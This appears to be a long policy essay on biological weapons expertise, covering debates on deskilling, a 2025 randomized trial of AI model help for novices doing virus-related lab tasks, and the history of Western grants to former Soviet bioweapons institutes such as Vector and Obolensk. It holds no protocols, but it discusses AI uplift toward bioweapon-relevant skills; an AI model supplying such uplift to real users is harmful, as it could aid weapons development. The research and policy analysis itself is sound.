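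Many American officials have argued that new technology is removing the need for trained people, a process called *deskilling*. A 2009 national strategy predicted that the barriers of technical expertise and cost would keep falling, putting a powerful biological weapon within reach of many of America's adversaries. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate in 2013 that dangerous materials and the people able to use them moved easily around the world.

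Vogel describes a 2012 workshop in London where two speakers gave rival accounts of how biotechnology develops. Gerald Epstein, of the Department of Homeland Security, presented a "biotech revolution" in which information, equipment and expertise spread steadily and the threat grows with them. Paul Martin, a sociologist, described a slower "biotech evolution". Drawing on case studies that followed technologies for 20 or 30 years, he found that most new biotechnology never became useful, and that the rest typically took about 35 years. These were commercial technologies, developed by companies that have to satisfy regulators and make a profit, unlike weapons programmes. Vogel acknowledges that they are only indirect evidence about weapons.

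Vogel also used laboratory work to test the idea of deskilling. In 2008 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that it had built the complete genome of a small bacterium. The work had taken ten researchers several years, with help from three specialist companies. She inferred that bigger projects needed more skill and teamwork, even though anyone could buy the materials.

Critics can reasonably reply that the first team to do something has to solve problems that later teams can avoid, and that suppliers often turn the solutions into kits. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claims would still hold after CRISPR, a gene-editing method published in 2012 that was much faster and more precise than earlier ones. Eden thought the book raised the right questions, such as which skills the new tool required and which it made unnecessary, but didn't claim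 to know the answers.

According to George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools, including artificial intelligence, create problems that take new expertise to solve. That is probably true of almost every tool, but it leaves open how rare the new expertise is. If a technique once took ten years to master and a graduate student can now learn it in a few months, it still requires some tacit knowledge, but far more people can acquire it. Vogel has been similarly cautious about synthetic biology. According to NC State, where she worked, she did not think terrorists could readily exploit the field, but she saw large gaps in what anyone knew about its everyday laboratory work.

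### A trial of AI help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether software can replace a teacher. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

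The participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. The researchers set the goals but did not explain the methods, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

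The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because only nine people succeeded in total. Its design assumed success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

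Other measures suggested a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They designed that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

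The details partly support Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if people learn laboratory skills by watching. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. But more than half of the people without AI also learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because students traditionally learn it from a mentor. Some tacit skills seem easier to learn alone than the theory implies. Far fewer people completed the whole sequence.

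Computer-based tests have shown larger effects. In *Novice Uplift*, a commentary on a study by Zhang and colleagues, thinkingaides reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent. The study's headline figure was a 4.16-fold improvement, more than those rounded percentages imply. The participants did no physical laboratory work, and even with AI they got most answers wrong.

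The Hong trial's results will become outdated. It tested models from mid-2025, and its participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues note that developers have since built biology-specific AI systems that make fewer errors, and they warn against treating the result as a worst case. But participants also had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real novice would have to obtain. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology*, the research group's own summary, presents the trial as a baseline for later comparisons.

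A hostile state would also be likely to employ trained scientists rather than novices. Iran had trained biologists and wanted experience from Russia that they lacked. Trained scientists can ask better questions and are more likely to spot a wrong answer, so Hong and colleagues suggest that AI may help them more than it helps novices. A good model might give such a team some of the advice that once required a foreign consultant, but probably not the practice that comes from working beside one. The trial included no trained biologists, so it cannot show how much AI would help them.

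## Did civilian research preserve weapons skills or spread them?

Western grants mostly paid whole teams to work in their old laboratories, where skills learned by practice last longest. Some critics therefore suspected that the money was preserving weapons expertise in Russia, and others feared that it was helping to spread that expertise abroad. There is fairly good evidence that the grants preserved skills, although many of the teams had stayed together before much Western money reached them. There is little evidence on whether the grants spread skills abroad, because biotechnology was spreading quickly everywhere at the time and their effect is hard to separate from that trend.

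### The auditors' warning

In April 2000 the US government was preparing to increase its spending on the institutes about tenfold. GAO warned Congress that the larger programme could sustain Russia's biological weapons infrastructure and maintain or even improve its scientists' weapons skills. The auditors were particularly concerned about biodefence research, because scientists who study how to protect people from a weapon stay in practice with the germs and techniques involved. They also pointed out that if Americans paid for an institute that Moscow would otherwise have supported, Moscow could spend the savings on military institutes that Americans had never been allowed to enter.

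The officials who ran the programmes accepted that the risk of preserving weapons skills was real, and some evidence from Biopreparat supported this. Alibek, its former deputy chief, told GAO that Biopreparat's leaders tolerated foreign funding because they had no money of their own and the grants kept the institutes intact and scientifically active. A senior ISTC official said that Biopreparat had recently fired the director of a leading institute that had received substantial American funding. Biopreparat could apparently still decide who ran the institute even though it no longer financed it.

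Some conservative members of Congress opposed joint research on dangerous germs because it might help Russia keep its weapons teams together. According to Tucker in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Anne Harrington, who coordinated the State Department's work with the scientists, replied that Russia would study these germs anyway, so the United States should engage the key experts and steer them in a peaceful direction. After the audit, the State, Defense and Energy Departments jointly said the benefits "far outweigh the remaining risks", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Report Highlights Downside of Helping ex-Soviet BW Centres* (2000). Floyd Spence, the Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, was less sure and asked Congress to watch for unintended consequences.

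### Did the money keep the teams together?

Institute directors told GAO that ISTC grants were crucial to their budgets and helped them retain their core scientists. Supporters and critics of the programmes could both cite this as evidence. Judith Miller, one of the reporters who had interviewed the scientists Iran tried to recruit, later wrote an opinion article, *From bioweapons lab, a formula for peace*. She credits the director of Vector, the virology institute in Siberia, with an openness that let him both preserve his institute and stop Iran from recruiting his scientists.

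The timing suggests that the grants were only partly responsible for keeping scientists at their institutes. In 1996, 4 per cent of the ISTC's projects involved former bioweapons specialists, according to Issues in Science and Technology. By then Obolensk was through the worst of its staff losses and still had most of its senior scientists, so it had kept them with little Western help. The grants probably mattered more after 1997, when American funding rose sharply and wages had been low for years.

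The argument that grants freed Russian money for military work is also weak for the 1990s. Grants could free only money that Moscow would otherwise have spent, and it had already cut Obolensk's budget by about 90 percent. Over six years, the United States spent less on all the biological institutes than Obolensk alone had received in 1991.

The argument that foreign grants freed Russian money is stronger for the years after 2000. David Hoffman of the Washington Post, whose report from Obolensk appears in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2000), wrote that Western aid to the institute there would soon reach about $4.5 million a year, including money for security, while its director was pleading with Moscow for about $3 million. If officials in Moscow turned him down because they knew that foreigners would pay, the grants freed some Russian money. Outsiders could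 not trace it because they could not see the military institutes' budgets.

### Vector

Vector received more American biological aid than any other former weapons institute. Miller put the total at about $30 million by 2006, including a $1 million emergency grant in 1998 from the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme.

The Pentagon's research with the Vector and Obolensk institutes began with eight pilot projects in 1997. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, managed them and set out a longer plan in its report to the Pentagon, *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*. According to Smithson, the academy wanted to spend $10 million a year for ten years. The Pentagon agreed to expand the work but chose to run some of it itself. It spent $5.5 million on joint research with dangerous germs at the two institutes between 1997 and 1999.

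The National Research Council's *Ensuring Appropriate Use of Biological Assets* (2013) lists five pilot projects at Vector: studies of hepatitis C, the monkeypox virus genome and rodent-borne viruses, a test kit for a parasitic infection, and tests of a possible drug against several dangerous viruses. The parasite project ended because neither government thought it a priority. The other seven pilots helped persuade both to support a larger programme.

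These projects were deliberately kept fairly close to the scientists' old work. An American official told Smithson that to milk a rattlesnake you have to grab it by the head. The Pentagon wanted to reach the leading weapons experts, who knew most about dangerous germs, so it planned to start with research on those germs and gradually move the scientists to other subjects. This was a sensible way to win their cooperation, but in the early years the grants paid for the kind of practice that critics worried about.

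Smallpox research raised this concern most sharply. The World Health Organization (WHO) authorises only two laboratories to hold the smallpox virus, Vector and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. In 1996 the WHO decided to destroy the remaining stocks, but it postponed this until 2002, partly because hostile states or terrorists might have secret samples. From 2000 to 2006 scientists at Vector worked with the CDC to compare the genetic structure of different strains and look for possible drugs. The National Research Council called the studies generally successful, despite slow approvals, trouble getting money to the researchers and interruptions in communication. The cooperation ended in 2007.

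Commercial work could not have kept these scientists in practice with smallpox, since no company could legally hold the virus, so the American money helped to sustain a rare skill. But Russia would presumably have kept its smallpox collection and some staff to look after it anyway, and the joint projects let American scientists take part in research that might have gone on without them. The Pentagon had also planned to station an American scientist at Vector if the smallpox projects went ahead, which would have let it see the work much more closely.

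The United States also improved security and safety at Vector, where it planned to spend between $1 million and $1.5 million on fences, sensors, cameras, safer laboratories and training for guards. GAO thought that such upgrades could in theory support later weapons research, since a safe laboratory is useful for any work with dangerous germs. But Vector held more than 15,000 viral strains, and a non-governmental study had reported thefts of dangerous germs from institutes in Russia, Georgia and Kazakhstan. Better security protected Russia as well as other countries from theft, and a government that wanted to return Vector to weapons work could have paid for the upgrades itself.

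Some of Vector's other work was far from weapons research. One of its spin-off companies made diagnostic kits, and another made an enriched milk product for children. The largest, Vector-Pharm, mainly bought medicines in bulk from abroad and packaged them for Russian customers. Smithson reported that it claimed to be Russia's tenth largest drug manufacturer in 1998. A virologist who spent ten years managing a packaging line would have lost much of the practice needed for weapons work, so commercial work probably eroded weapons skills more than grant-funded research did.

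### Obolensk

The bacteriology institute at Obolensk depended more visibly on Western money. *In Gamble, U.S. Supports Russian Germ Warfare*, a New York Times report from 2000, put the institute's staff at 1,125, about half its peak, and reported that American aid, much of it through the ISTC, paid for about half its budget. American funding had risen sharply in 1997, after the institute's director, General Nikolai Urakov, turned down an approach from Iran. Urakov had run the institute in Soviet times, so the grants supported its old management as well as its scientists.

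Scientists at Obolensk worked on drug-resistant tuberculosis and prepared to manufacture insulin. The three pilot projects there covered tuberculosis, a brucellosis vaccine and anthrax monitoring. Smithson described a company on the site that made nutrient mixtures for growing microbes. Its output rose from 15 tons in 1995 to 50 tons in 1999, and it held over 40 per cent of the Russian market. Hospital laboratories need these mixtures, and so does anyone producing bacteria for weapons.

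Some research was closer to the institute's past weapons work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon agency, gave an Obolensk weapons veteran $175,000 over two years to study the bacterium that causes glanders, a disease of horses that can also infect people. He was looking for genetic differences between it and a related species that could lead to diagnostic tests and vaccines. American scientists had stopped working on these bacteria decades earlier and knew little about them. The grant bought him equipment that was standard in American laboratories but rare in Russia. Because he was already an expert, the grant improved the former weapons institute's research capacity as well as preserving it.

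A $500,000 ISTC grant paid for anthrax research with Northern Arizona University and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The scientists wanted to identify which region an anthrax sample came from, which would help investigators trace an outbreak. They also wanted to learn more about what makes some strains dangerous, knowledge that helps vaccine designers but could also help weapons designers.

The state of Obolensk in 2000 suggests that the institute had lost much of its weapons capability. Soviet scientists had used five of the nine floors in its main building for weapons research. When Hoffman visited that year, only one floor was still devoted to the most dangerous germs, and the airlocks on two others looked unused. He saw just one guard at the front door and another at the gate. The United States had agreed to pay nearly $1 million for more guards, cameras and other protection. The institute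 that Western money preserved was much smaller than the Soviet one, but it still held one of the world's largest anthrax collections.

### The anthrax paper

In December 1997, scientists at Obolensk published a paper in the British journal *Vaccine* about an anthrax strain they had genetically modified. American military scientists worried that the strain might defeat the vaccine they planned to give their troops. A 1998 CBS News report, *Russians Develop New Anthrax Strain*, quoted a colonel at the US Army's infectious disease institute who wanted a sample to test. He and other specialists thought the American vaccine would probably still work, and another colonel said it would be very difficult to produce large quantities of anthrax for warfare.

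Outsiders could not be sure why the Russians had made the strain. One of the scientists, Nikolai Staritsin, told the New York Times that he and his colleagues had wanted to know what might happen if a similar change occurred in nature. He said they had not tried to make a vaccine-resistant strain and that the result was too unstable to be useful as a weapon. An American scientist asked, "How do you gauge intent?" and thought that some people would see an attempt to build a nastier weapon and others would not.

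The experiment took place in 1993, the year after Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work and the year before the ISTC made its first grants, so Western money did not pay for it. This supports Harrington's argument that Russian scientists would study dangerous germs with or without Western partners. But the ISTC later supported Staritsin's research on anthrax, so the programme helped keep a scientist with this experience at work in the same institute.

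The dispute over the sample also showed the limits of the cooperation that the grants secured. In 2000 Staritsin and a colleague took two harmless vaccine strains to the CDC and to the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. Officials hoped this would establish a legal route for sending more dangerous samples, and they expected the modified strain within about a year. *DIA Hopes to Grow Anthrax Variant to Test Vaccine* (Rhem, 2001), a Pentagon news story, reported that the Americans still had not received it in September 2001. The Defense Intelligence Agency was by then seeking legal approval to make its own version, which it said the treaty allowed for defensive purposes. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites an August 2002 newspaper report of a continuing dispute over an anthrax sample, presumably the same one. By then the United States was one of Obolensk's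 main funders, but it had apparently still not received the material it most wanted.

### What access revealed

Supporters' best reply to the argument that the grants preserved weapons skills was that they let outsiders into institutes that had been secret a decade earlier. By 2000, American-funded projects had given visitors some access to more than 30 of about 50 non-military institutes, including 15 of the 20 in Russia that the State Department considered most important. According to GAO, the Defense Department told Congress that January that it had "high confidence" that institutes such as Vector and Obolensk were not doing offensive work at the time.

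Earlier visits had gone much worse. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), a chapter in the same yearbook as Rissanen's. British and American experts first visited Obolensk, Vector and two other Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, after long negotiations that gave the Soviet side time to clean up. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers, citing quarantine rules that Kelly thought spurious. At Vector, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

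By 2000, vaccinated American scientists could enter the high-security laboratories at Obolensk, and Vector's director had let an American journalist tour his institute. Dozens of Americans had worked with Obolensk's scientists, and a large weapons project is much harder to hide from regular colleagues than from inspectors on a short visit. The Defense Department ran some of these projects and had an interest in reporting success, but its confidence was reasonable, although a few people could still have done secret work in a large institute.

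The grants succeeded partly because formal inspections had failed. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia signed a joint statement, the Trilateral Agreement, that allowed visits to any non-military biological site. Inspectors gave about 24 hours' notice and could ask about a site's past. In October 1993 and January 1994 they returned to Obolensk and visited three other Russian sites, where they found signs of biological activity since 1975, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings. But Russia would not let them explore neighbouring facilities unless they gave up visits to other sites. It also refused to open its military institutes, and the three governments began to argue about the rules for visiting them.

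American companies had their own objections to inspections. In February 1994 Russian inspectors visited two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which agreed to the visits only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly wrote that the visits shocked the American drug industry. Later in 1994 Russia halted the inspections.

Access through grants was more regular and friendlier but narrower, since American visitors went mainly to see the projects they were paying for. Smithson notes that the National Academy of Sciences thought the ISTC's 20 days' notice inadequate for dangerous germs, because the ISTC had designed its rules for financial checks at closed nuclear cities. Officials at Obolensk and Vector could also refuse a collaborator's question without breaking a treaty commitment. But Smithson thought the programme had made progress with the scientists because it avoided accusations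 about past violations.

The US Defense Department had confidence in two institutes but not in the whole country. At least 15 non-military institutes had received no money from the ISTC, and the Americans had little access to them. They had not entered any of the four or more institutes under the Russian Defence Ministry. In December 1998 Russian and American officers agreed in principle to exchange visits to military biodefence sites, and by the end of 1999 some of the closed institutes were showing interest in joint research. But in March 2000 American officials told GAO that they still worried about offensive work there. The Defense Department also reported that the generals who had directed the Soviet weapons programme were now running Russia's much smaller biodefence programme. Rissanen records that in April 2002 the US government decided not to certify that Russia was complying with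 the treaty.

The safeguards on each grant could not remove the risk that civilian research would preserve weapons skills. Pledges, audits and collaborators could reduce misuse of a project while it was running, but officials acknowledged to GAO that none of these measures would stop a scientist from later taking skills or results to a closed military institute. GAO's auditors had not tested how well the safeguards worked. The Pentagon's report of January 2000 covered what Vector and Obolensk were doing at the time, but the risk from preserved skills depended on what a future Russian government might do.

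Some Western sceptics opposed joint laboratories because they feared that Russia might do offensive research in them, or that a new Communist government might expel the Westerners and keep the laboratories. Smithson thought that secret work was unlikely in a joint laboratory, and that giving up years of access because of a possible future election would be too cautious. Her argument about secret work during the partnership is persuasive, but the fear of expulsion is harder to dismiss because the skills and equipment would stay in Russia after the foreigners left.

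### What the programmes spread

Western programmes encouraged the institutes to publish, travel, train their staff and find foreign customers, all of which could spread knowledge that the Soviet system had kept secret. In the early 2000s the Defense Department held four conferences in St Petersburg for the scientists it funded, and hundreds of investigators from the former Soviet Union, Europe and the United States presented their projects at its conferences. The National Research Council thought the conferences had helped open up isolated programmes. Openness made it easier to check what the scientists were doing, but it also gave more people access to what they knew.

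Training and equipment mostly spread Western biotechnology into the former weapons institutes. The ISTC's courses on laboratory and manufacturing standards, animal care and research ethics taught Russian scientists what drug companies elsewhere already knew. Similarly, DARPA's grant for the glanders project brought a standard laboratory tool from a rich country to a poor one.

Less is known about what the institutes passed on to others. Vector sold diagnostic kits in Russia and neighbouring countries. Smithson reported that Obolensk was seeking joint ventures with German and Israeli drug companies and with partners in Vietnam, and that it and Vector were apparently working with the Chinese on interferon, a protein used to treat viral infections and some cancers. The military institute at Sergiev Posad, which was closed to American inspectors, had been working on vaccine tablets with the South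 Korean company Hyundai.

The institute in St Petersburg had licensed Asian and Latin American companies to make erythropoietin, a protein drug for anaemia. Western companies had sold the drug since the end of the 1980s, so buyers could learn about it without a former weapons institute. The licence probably lowered the price or saved time, but it is weak evidence that weapons expertise was spreading. An enquiry about how to handle a particularly dangerous germ would have been more worrying, and Vector's director said he refused such requests from Iran.

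Some of the best documented transfers of the institutes' specialised knowledge went to the United States. The Pentagon paid for research on germs that American scientists had neglected, and Obolensk sent samples to American laboratories. An American scientist at the institute's 2000 conference told the New York Times that the Russians were "way ahead of us in many areas despite their obsolete equipment". Officials wanted this knowledge because it could improve American defences, but the transfers still spread it. Knowledge can also spread without a grant. After Obolensk published its paper on the modified anthrax strain, American officials planned to make the strain themselves.

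Security projects also spread capability. In 2000 the Defense Department was spending about $4 million to make two institutes in Kazakhstan more secure, and it hoped less protected laboratories would move their collections there. It later paid for new laboratories in Georgia and Kazakhstan where scientists could study and store dangerous germs. A modern laboratory reduces the risk of theft and helps a country detect outbreaks, but it also gives that country more people trained to work with dangerous germs. The risk depends largely on who supervises the laboratory and whether those supervisors stay.

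Meanwhile, biotechnology was spreading without any help from these programmes. Paul Jackson, a biologist at Los Alamos, told CBS News that any competent laboratory could do what the Obolensk scientists had done with anthrax. He may have underestimated the practical skill involved, as Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably argue. But the researchers who made a polio virus in New York in 2002 and those who developed CRISPR a decade later did not rely on Biopreparat's work. The Soviet weapons programme had itself drawn on advances in genetic engineering after 1972. By the 1990s a foreign government that wanted general molecular biology skills could send students to ordinary universities, so the former weapons institutes could contribute most through their experience with weapons.

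### How to tell the difference

Timing could help separate the two kinds of diffusion. If the programmes spread skills, foreign laboratories that worked with the funded institutes should have adopted particular techniques earlier than similar laboratories that did not. Researchers could trace this through scientific papers and patents, which list co-authors, funders and earlier work. Most of these records are public, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the former bioweapons institutes. The comparison would miss trade secrets, unpublished advice and skills that people learned by working together.

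Training and equipment would be easier to track. The ISTC and the American agencies knew whom they had trained and what they had bought, so they could have asked five or ten years later where each person worked, whether the equipment was still at the institute and who was using it. The published accounts mostly report how many projects, scientists and security systems the programmes paid for. These figures are useful for auditing the spending but give little information about where the skills went.

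Similar records could help measure preservation. If the grants kept weapons skills available to the Russian military, some ISTC project participants should later have moved to military institutes or taken contracts from them. The ISTC had a database of participants, but Russia would have held the employment records needed to trace them. Showing that the grants freed money for military work would require the Defence Ministry's biology budgets, which outsiders have never seen.

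The institutes that received no Western money could in principle serve as a comparison group. If they lost their weapons skills faster than Vector and Obolensk did, this would suggest that the grants had preserved those skills. But this comparison would have the same selection problem as the survey of grant holders, and outsiders knew least about the unfunded institutes because grants were usually how outsiders gained access.

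## What happened to the institutes when Western funding ended?

Foreigners learned most of what they knew about the civilian institutes by paying for projects there, mainly through the ISTC. On 11 August 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree to withdraw Russia from the ISTC, according to NTI's chronology, *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. The decree covered both the founding agreement and the protocol that had kept it provisionally in force.

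Under the agreement, the Moscow office could stay open for at most six months after Russia gave formal notice. But that December the ISTC's board warned that projects already under way in Russia could not finish properly before the end of 2014, and Russia delayed its departure to let them finish. The office closed in July 2015. In 2010, 342 of the ISTC's 448 continuing projects had been in Russia, so the centre lost most of its work when Russia left.

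### Why Russia left

Sergei Kislyak, who negotiated the ISTC's creation for Russia and was the Russian ambassador in Washington by 2011, said the centre had accomplished its mission and was "a little bit outdated". The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011) attributes the withdrawal to Russia's economic recovery. The country had almost $500 billion in currency reserves, and its government increasingly saw foreign aid as an embarrassing reminder of the 1990s.

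The ISTC's figures support Kislyak. In 2010 it awarded $25.5 million to more than 11,000 scientists, an average of at most about $2,300 each. That was roughly a year's pay for a senior Russian scientist in 2006, and wages had presumably risen since. In 2001, by contrast, a senior scientist could earn several years' salary from one year of grant work. By 2010 the grants could do much less to influence scientists' decisions to stay.

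Russia may also have had security reasons. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard's Belfer Center, told reporters that the Russian security service and the FBI had both long worried about scientists giving away state secrets on joint projects. He thought the Russians took the risk more seriously.

Adriaan van der Meer, the ISTC's director, and several American officials wanted the work in Russia to continue in some form. Van der Meer said it would be "very silly to destroy the investment" of over $1 billion. But American support for the grants had weakened too. In 2008 Congress learned that some institutes receiving American money were also working on Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr, and objected.

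A year earlier, GAO had studied the Energy Department's programmes and found that senior officials at many former Soviet laboratories no longer saw a need for Western money. Laboratory officials in Russia and Ukraine said the grants had helped them recruit and keep important staff who might otherwise have emigrated to the United States or another advanced country. They saw "little danger" of scientists moving to countries of concern.

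Some of the best evidence that the grants preserved weapons institutes comes from the people who ran those institutes. By their account, Western governments were, by 2007, paying scientists not to take jobs in the West. But GAO's study covered all weapons fields, and nuclear laboratories made up much of the Energy Department's work, so the finding may apply less well to the biological institutes.

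Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought the ISTC's support for weapons institutes had probably undone any good the centre did. Ryan replied that Russia's military institutes posed little threat compared with the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea, and that America and Russia were "not on the verge of war". This was reasonable in 2011, but it made the case for the grants depend on good relations with Moscow, which did not last.

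The equipment stayed behind as well. In December 2012 the ISTC's board was still urging Russia to let its institutes keep or transfer, free of tax and customs duty, the equipment the centre had given them. In the 1990s, sceptics had feared that a hostile Russian government might expel the Westerners and keep the joint laboratories. A milder version of this happened, negotiated over five years.

### The ISTC in Kazakhstan

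The remaining members signed a new agreement in December 2015, and Kazakhstan became the ISTC's official host, with headquarters in the Kazakh capital, Astana. Canada had already given notice that it was leaving. The board had also considered merging the ISTC with its sister centre in Ukraine but decided against it.

The ISTC gradually stopped being mainly a programme for weapons scientists. In 2014 it trained 218 specialists in laboratory safety and security at Kazakhstan's centre for quarantine diseases. Between 2016 and 2019 it worked with nuclear regulators in southern Africa, held a seminar on export controls in Central Asia and helped plan an exercise in Lebanon to prepare for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism. The change made sense because many of the senior scientists it had first tried to reach must have retired. Even a scientist who was 30 when the Soviet Union broke up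 was 54 when the ISTC left Moscow.

The centre is still active. According to the ISTC, its board in June 2024 included the European Union, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Norway, Kazakhstan and four other former Soviet states. In December 2025 the ISTC (2025) announced that it was installing a classroom simulator of a small nuclear reactor at an institute in Almaty, with American equipment and State Department backing. That month its board met online to set directions for 2026. The ISTC had also planned a meeting in Armenia for 2026, and the ISTC (2025) wanted a new "outreach narrative" to attract partners, which suggests that it has to work harder to raise money than it once did.

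The ISTC reports totals of more than 4,700 projects, 85,000 scientists and $1.5 billion. The Government of Kazakhstan's *80th ISTC Governing Board Meeting in Tokyo* (2025) gives lower totals of 4,500 projects and 76,000 scientists. It also reports just over 50 projects in Kazakhstan in ten years, with more than $100 million in funding. None of these figures separates former weapons scientists from other participants or shows what participants did afterwards.

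### Vector and Obolensk on Russian money

Vector and Obolensk survived the end of the grants because the Russian state took over as their main customer. Both institutes had moved to Rospotrebnadzor, the federal agency for consumer protection and public health, in the mid-2000s, so they were already part of a civilian agency when the ISTC left.

The Russian government also began to invest in biotechnology again. Gronvall and Attal-Juncqua (2023), in *Assessing the Trajectory of Biological Research and Development in the Russian Federation*, describe a biotechnology strategy that began in 2012 and a genetic technology programme for 2019 to 2027. The strategy was worth only $18 million but was the first of its kind since the Soviet period. They could not tell how effectively the government would carry out these plans, or whether it was also paying for secret work.

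They also surveyed twelve experts on Russian science and past weapons programmes. The experts answered anonymously, then saw each other's answers and could revise their own. Most rated Russian biotechnology as "advanced" and "somewhat innovative", behind the United States and China but possibly strong in vaccines and gene editing. The panel was small, and the survey took place before the sanctions that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Even so, the sector they described was in much better condition than the unheated laboratories of 1999.

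The COVID-19 pandemic gave the institutes a chance to show what they could do for the public. By March 2021 Russia had approved three vaccines, one of them Vector's EpiVacCorona. The best known, Sputnik V, came from the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow, which had earlier developed contamination detectors with an American company. Russia approved it in August 2020, before its trials had finished. A large trial, published in The Lancet the following February, found it safe and effective, although an international group of statisticians later questioned the data. In all, 57 countries approved it.

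Vector's vaccine has a much weaker record. Russia approved it in October 2020, also before a large trial, and officials soon claimed, based on early results, that it was 100 per cent effective. Some volunteers in the later trial arranged their own blood tests and reported no detectable antibodies. Vector answered that ordinary tests could not detect the antibodies its vaccine produced, and that people needed a test Vector had designed. The volunteers were not a random sample, and antibodies are only an indirect measure of protection. But a vaccine maker should not be the only one able to check whether its product works, and outside scientists had good reason to doubt this one.

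Conversion seems to have given Vector and Obolensk, both former weapons institutes, civilian work that did not depend on foreign money, since they have worked under a public health agency for about two decades. But it mostly failed to make them into businesses that could live off their customers. The state gave them their work, as it had in Soviet times, and could change it.

Western governments' third aim was to be confident that the institutes would stay civilian. This is harder to judge now than in 2000, because American collaborators and ISTC auditors no longer visit regularly. Vector's scientists publish papers, and the World Health Organization still has reason to inspect its smallpox laboratories. This gives outsiders some information, but much less than dozens of colleagues working on joint projects did.

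### The institutes that nobody redirected

Most recent alarm about Russian biological weapons concerns the Defence Ministry's own institutes. In 2002 the State Department declined to certify that Russia was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention. In April 2021 it went further, concluding that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the treaty's first two articles, which forbid making such weapons and require members to destroy any they have. The department repeated the accusation in 2024 and added that Russia was modernising the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute, the military body that includes the site at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow.

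The U.S. State Department (2025) again included a section on Russia's biological activities in its April report, alongside sections on China, North Korea and Iran. No 2026 edition seems to have come out by early October 2026. The intelligence behind these assessments is secret, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust the department. Its record on the Soviet programme gives some reason to trust it, because Western suspicions turned out to be too mild.

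The Russian government says that it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them, but it has never let international inspectors into the military laboratories. According to NTI, many of the officers who had run the Soviet programme took charge of the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament. The denials therefore rest partly on the word of people who had reason to hide their own past work.

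The most visible signs of activity are at Sergiyev Posad. Scientists there stopped almost all research after 1991 for lack of money and resumed it some years later. In 2021 the Defence Ministry began a large expansion, and spending that year was reportedly about five times its 2016 to 2020 level. Journalists who studied satellite images in 2024 counted ten new buildings, including at least four laboratories designed for the most dangerous germs.

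The construction does not prove that Russia is making weapons. High-containment laboratories are also needed to develop treatments and vaccines, and scientists at the same site produced an antibody treatment for Ebola in 1995. Russian state media broadcast footage of the defence minister touring the site, so the government was not hiding its existence. But a military institute with a weapons past and no foreign visitors cannot easily show that its purposes are peaceful. In the survey by Gronvall and Attal-Juncqua, one expert said that because Russian scientists are so well trained, "the development of anything nefarious is simply a question of political will and funding."

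The programmes never redirected the military institutes, so Sergiyev Posad does not prove that redirection failed. As of 2001, none of the four biological institutes under the Defence Ministry had applied for an ISTC grant. If Russia restarted an offensive programme at Sergiyev Posad, the failure would lie with the inspection talks of the 1990s, which broke down over these military sites.

Sergiyev Posad also weakens the argument that Western money kept Russian weapons skills alive. It lost its funding like the others, got little or no Western help, and still recovered when the Russian state was ready to pay. Perhaps Vector and Obolensk would also have recovered without Western help.

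The grants could still have contributed to the expansion in two ways. Scientists whom the ISTC kept in work might later have moved to the military institutes, and grants to civilian institutes might have freed Russian money for military ones. The first is possible, but nobody outside Russia has the employment records to check it. The second seems unlikely because the expansion began more than a decade after Russia decided it no longer wanted the grants and six years after the Moscow office closed.

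### Russia accuses the American programmes

While Washington was accusing Russia, Russian officials were making accusations about laboratories the United States had funded in other countries. In 2010, the year of Medvedev's decree, Russia claimed that the Pentagon was building weapons laboratories in Georgia. The Defense Department had funded a laboratory there, but to study and store dangerous germs. The Soviet Union had made a similar accusation in the 1980s, when it spread a story that the American military had created HIV. In 1987 the United States threatened to end joint AIDS research unless the campaign stopped.

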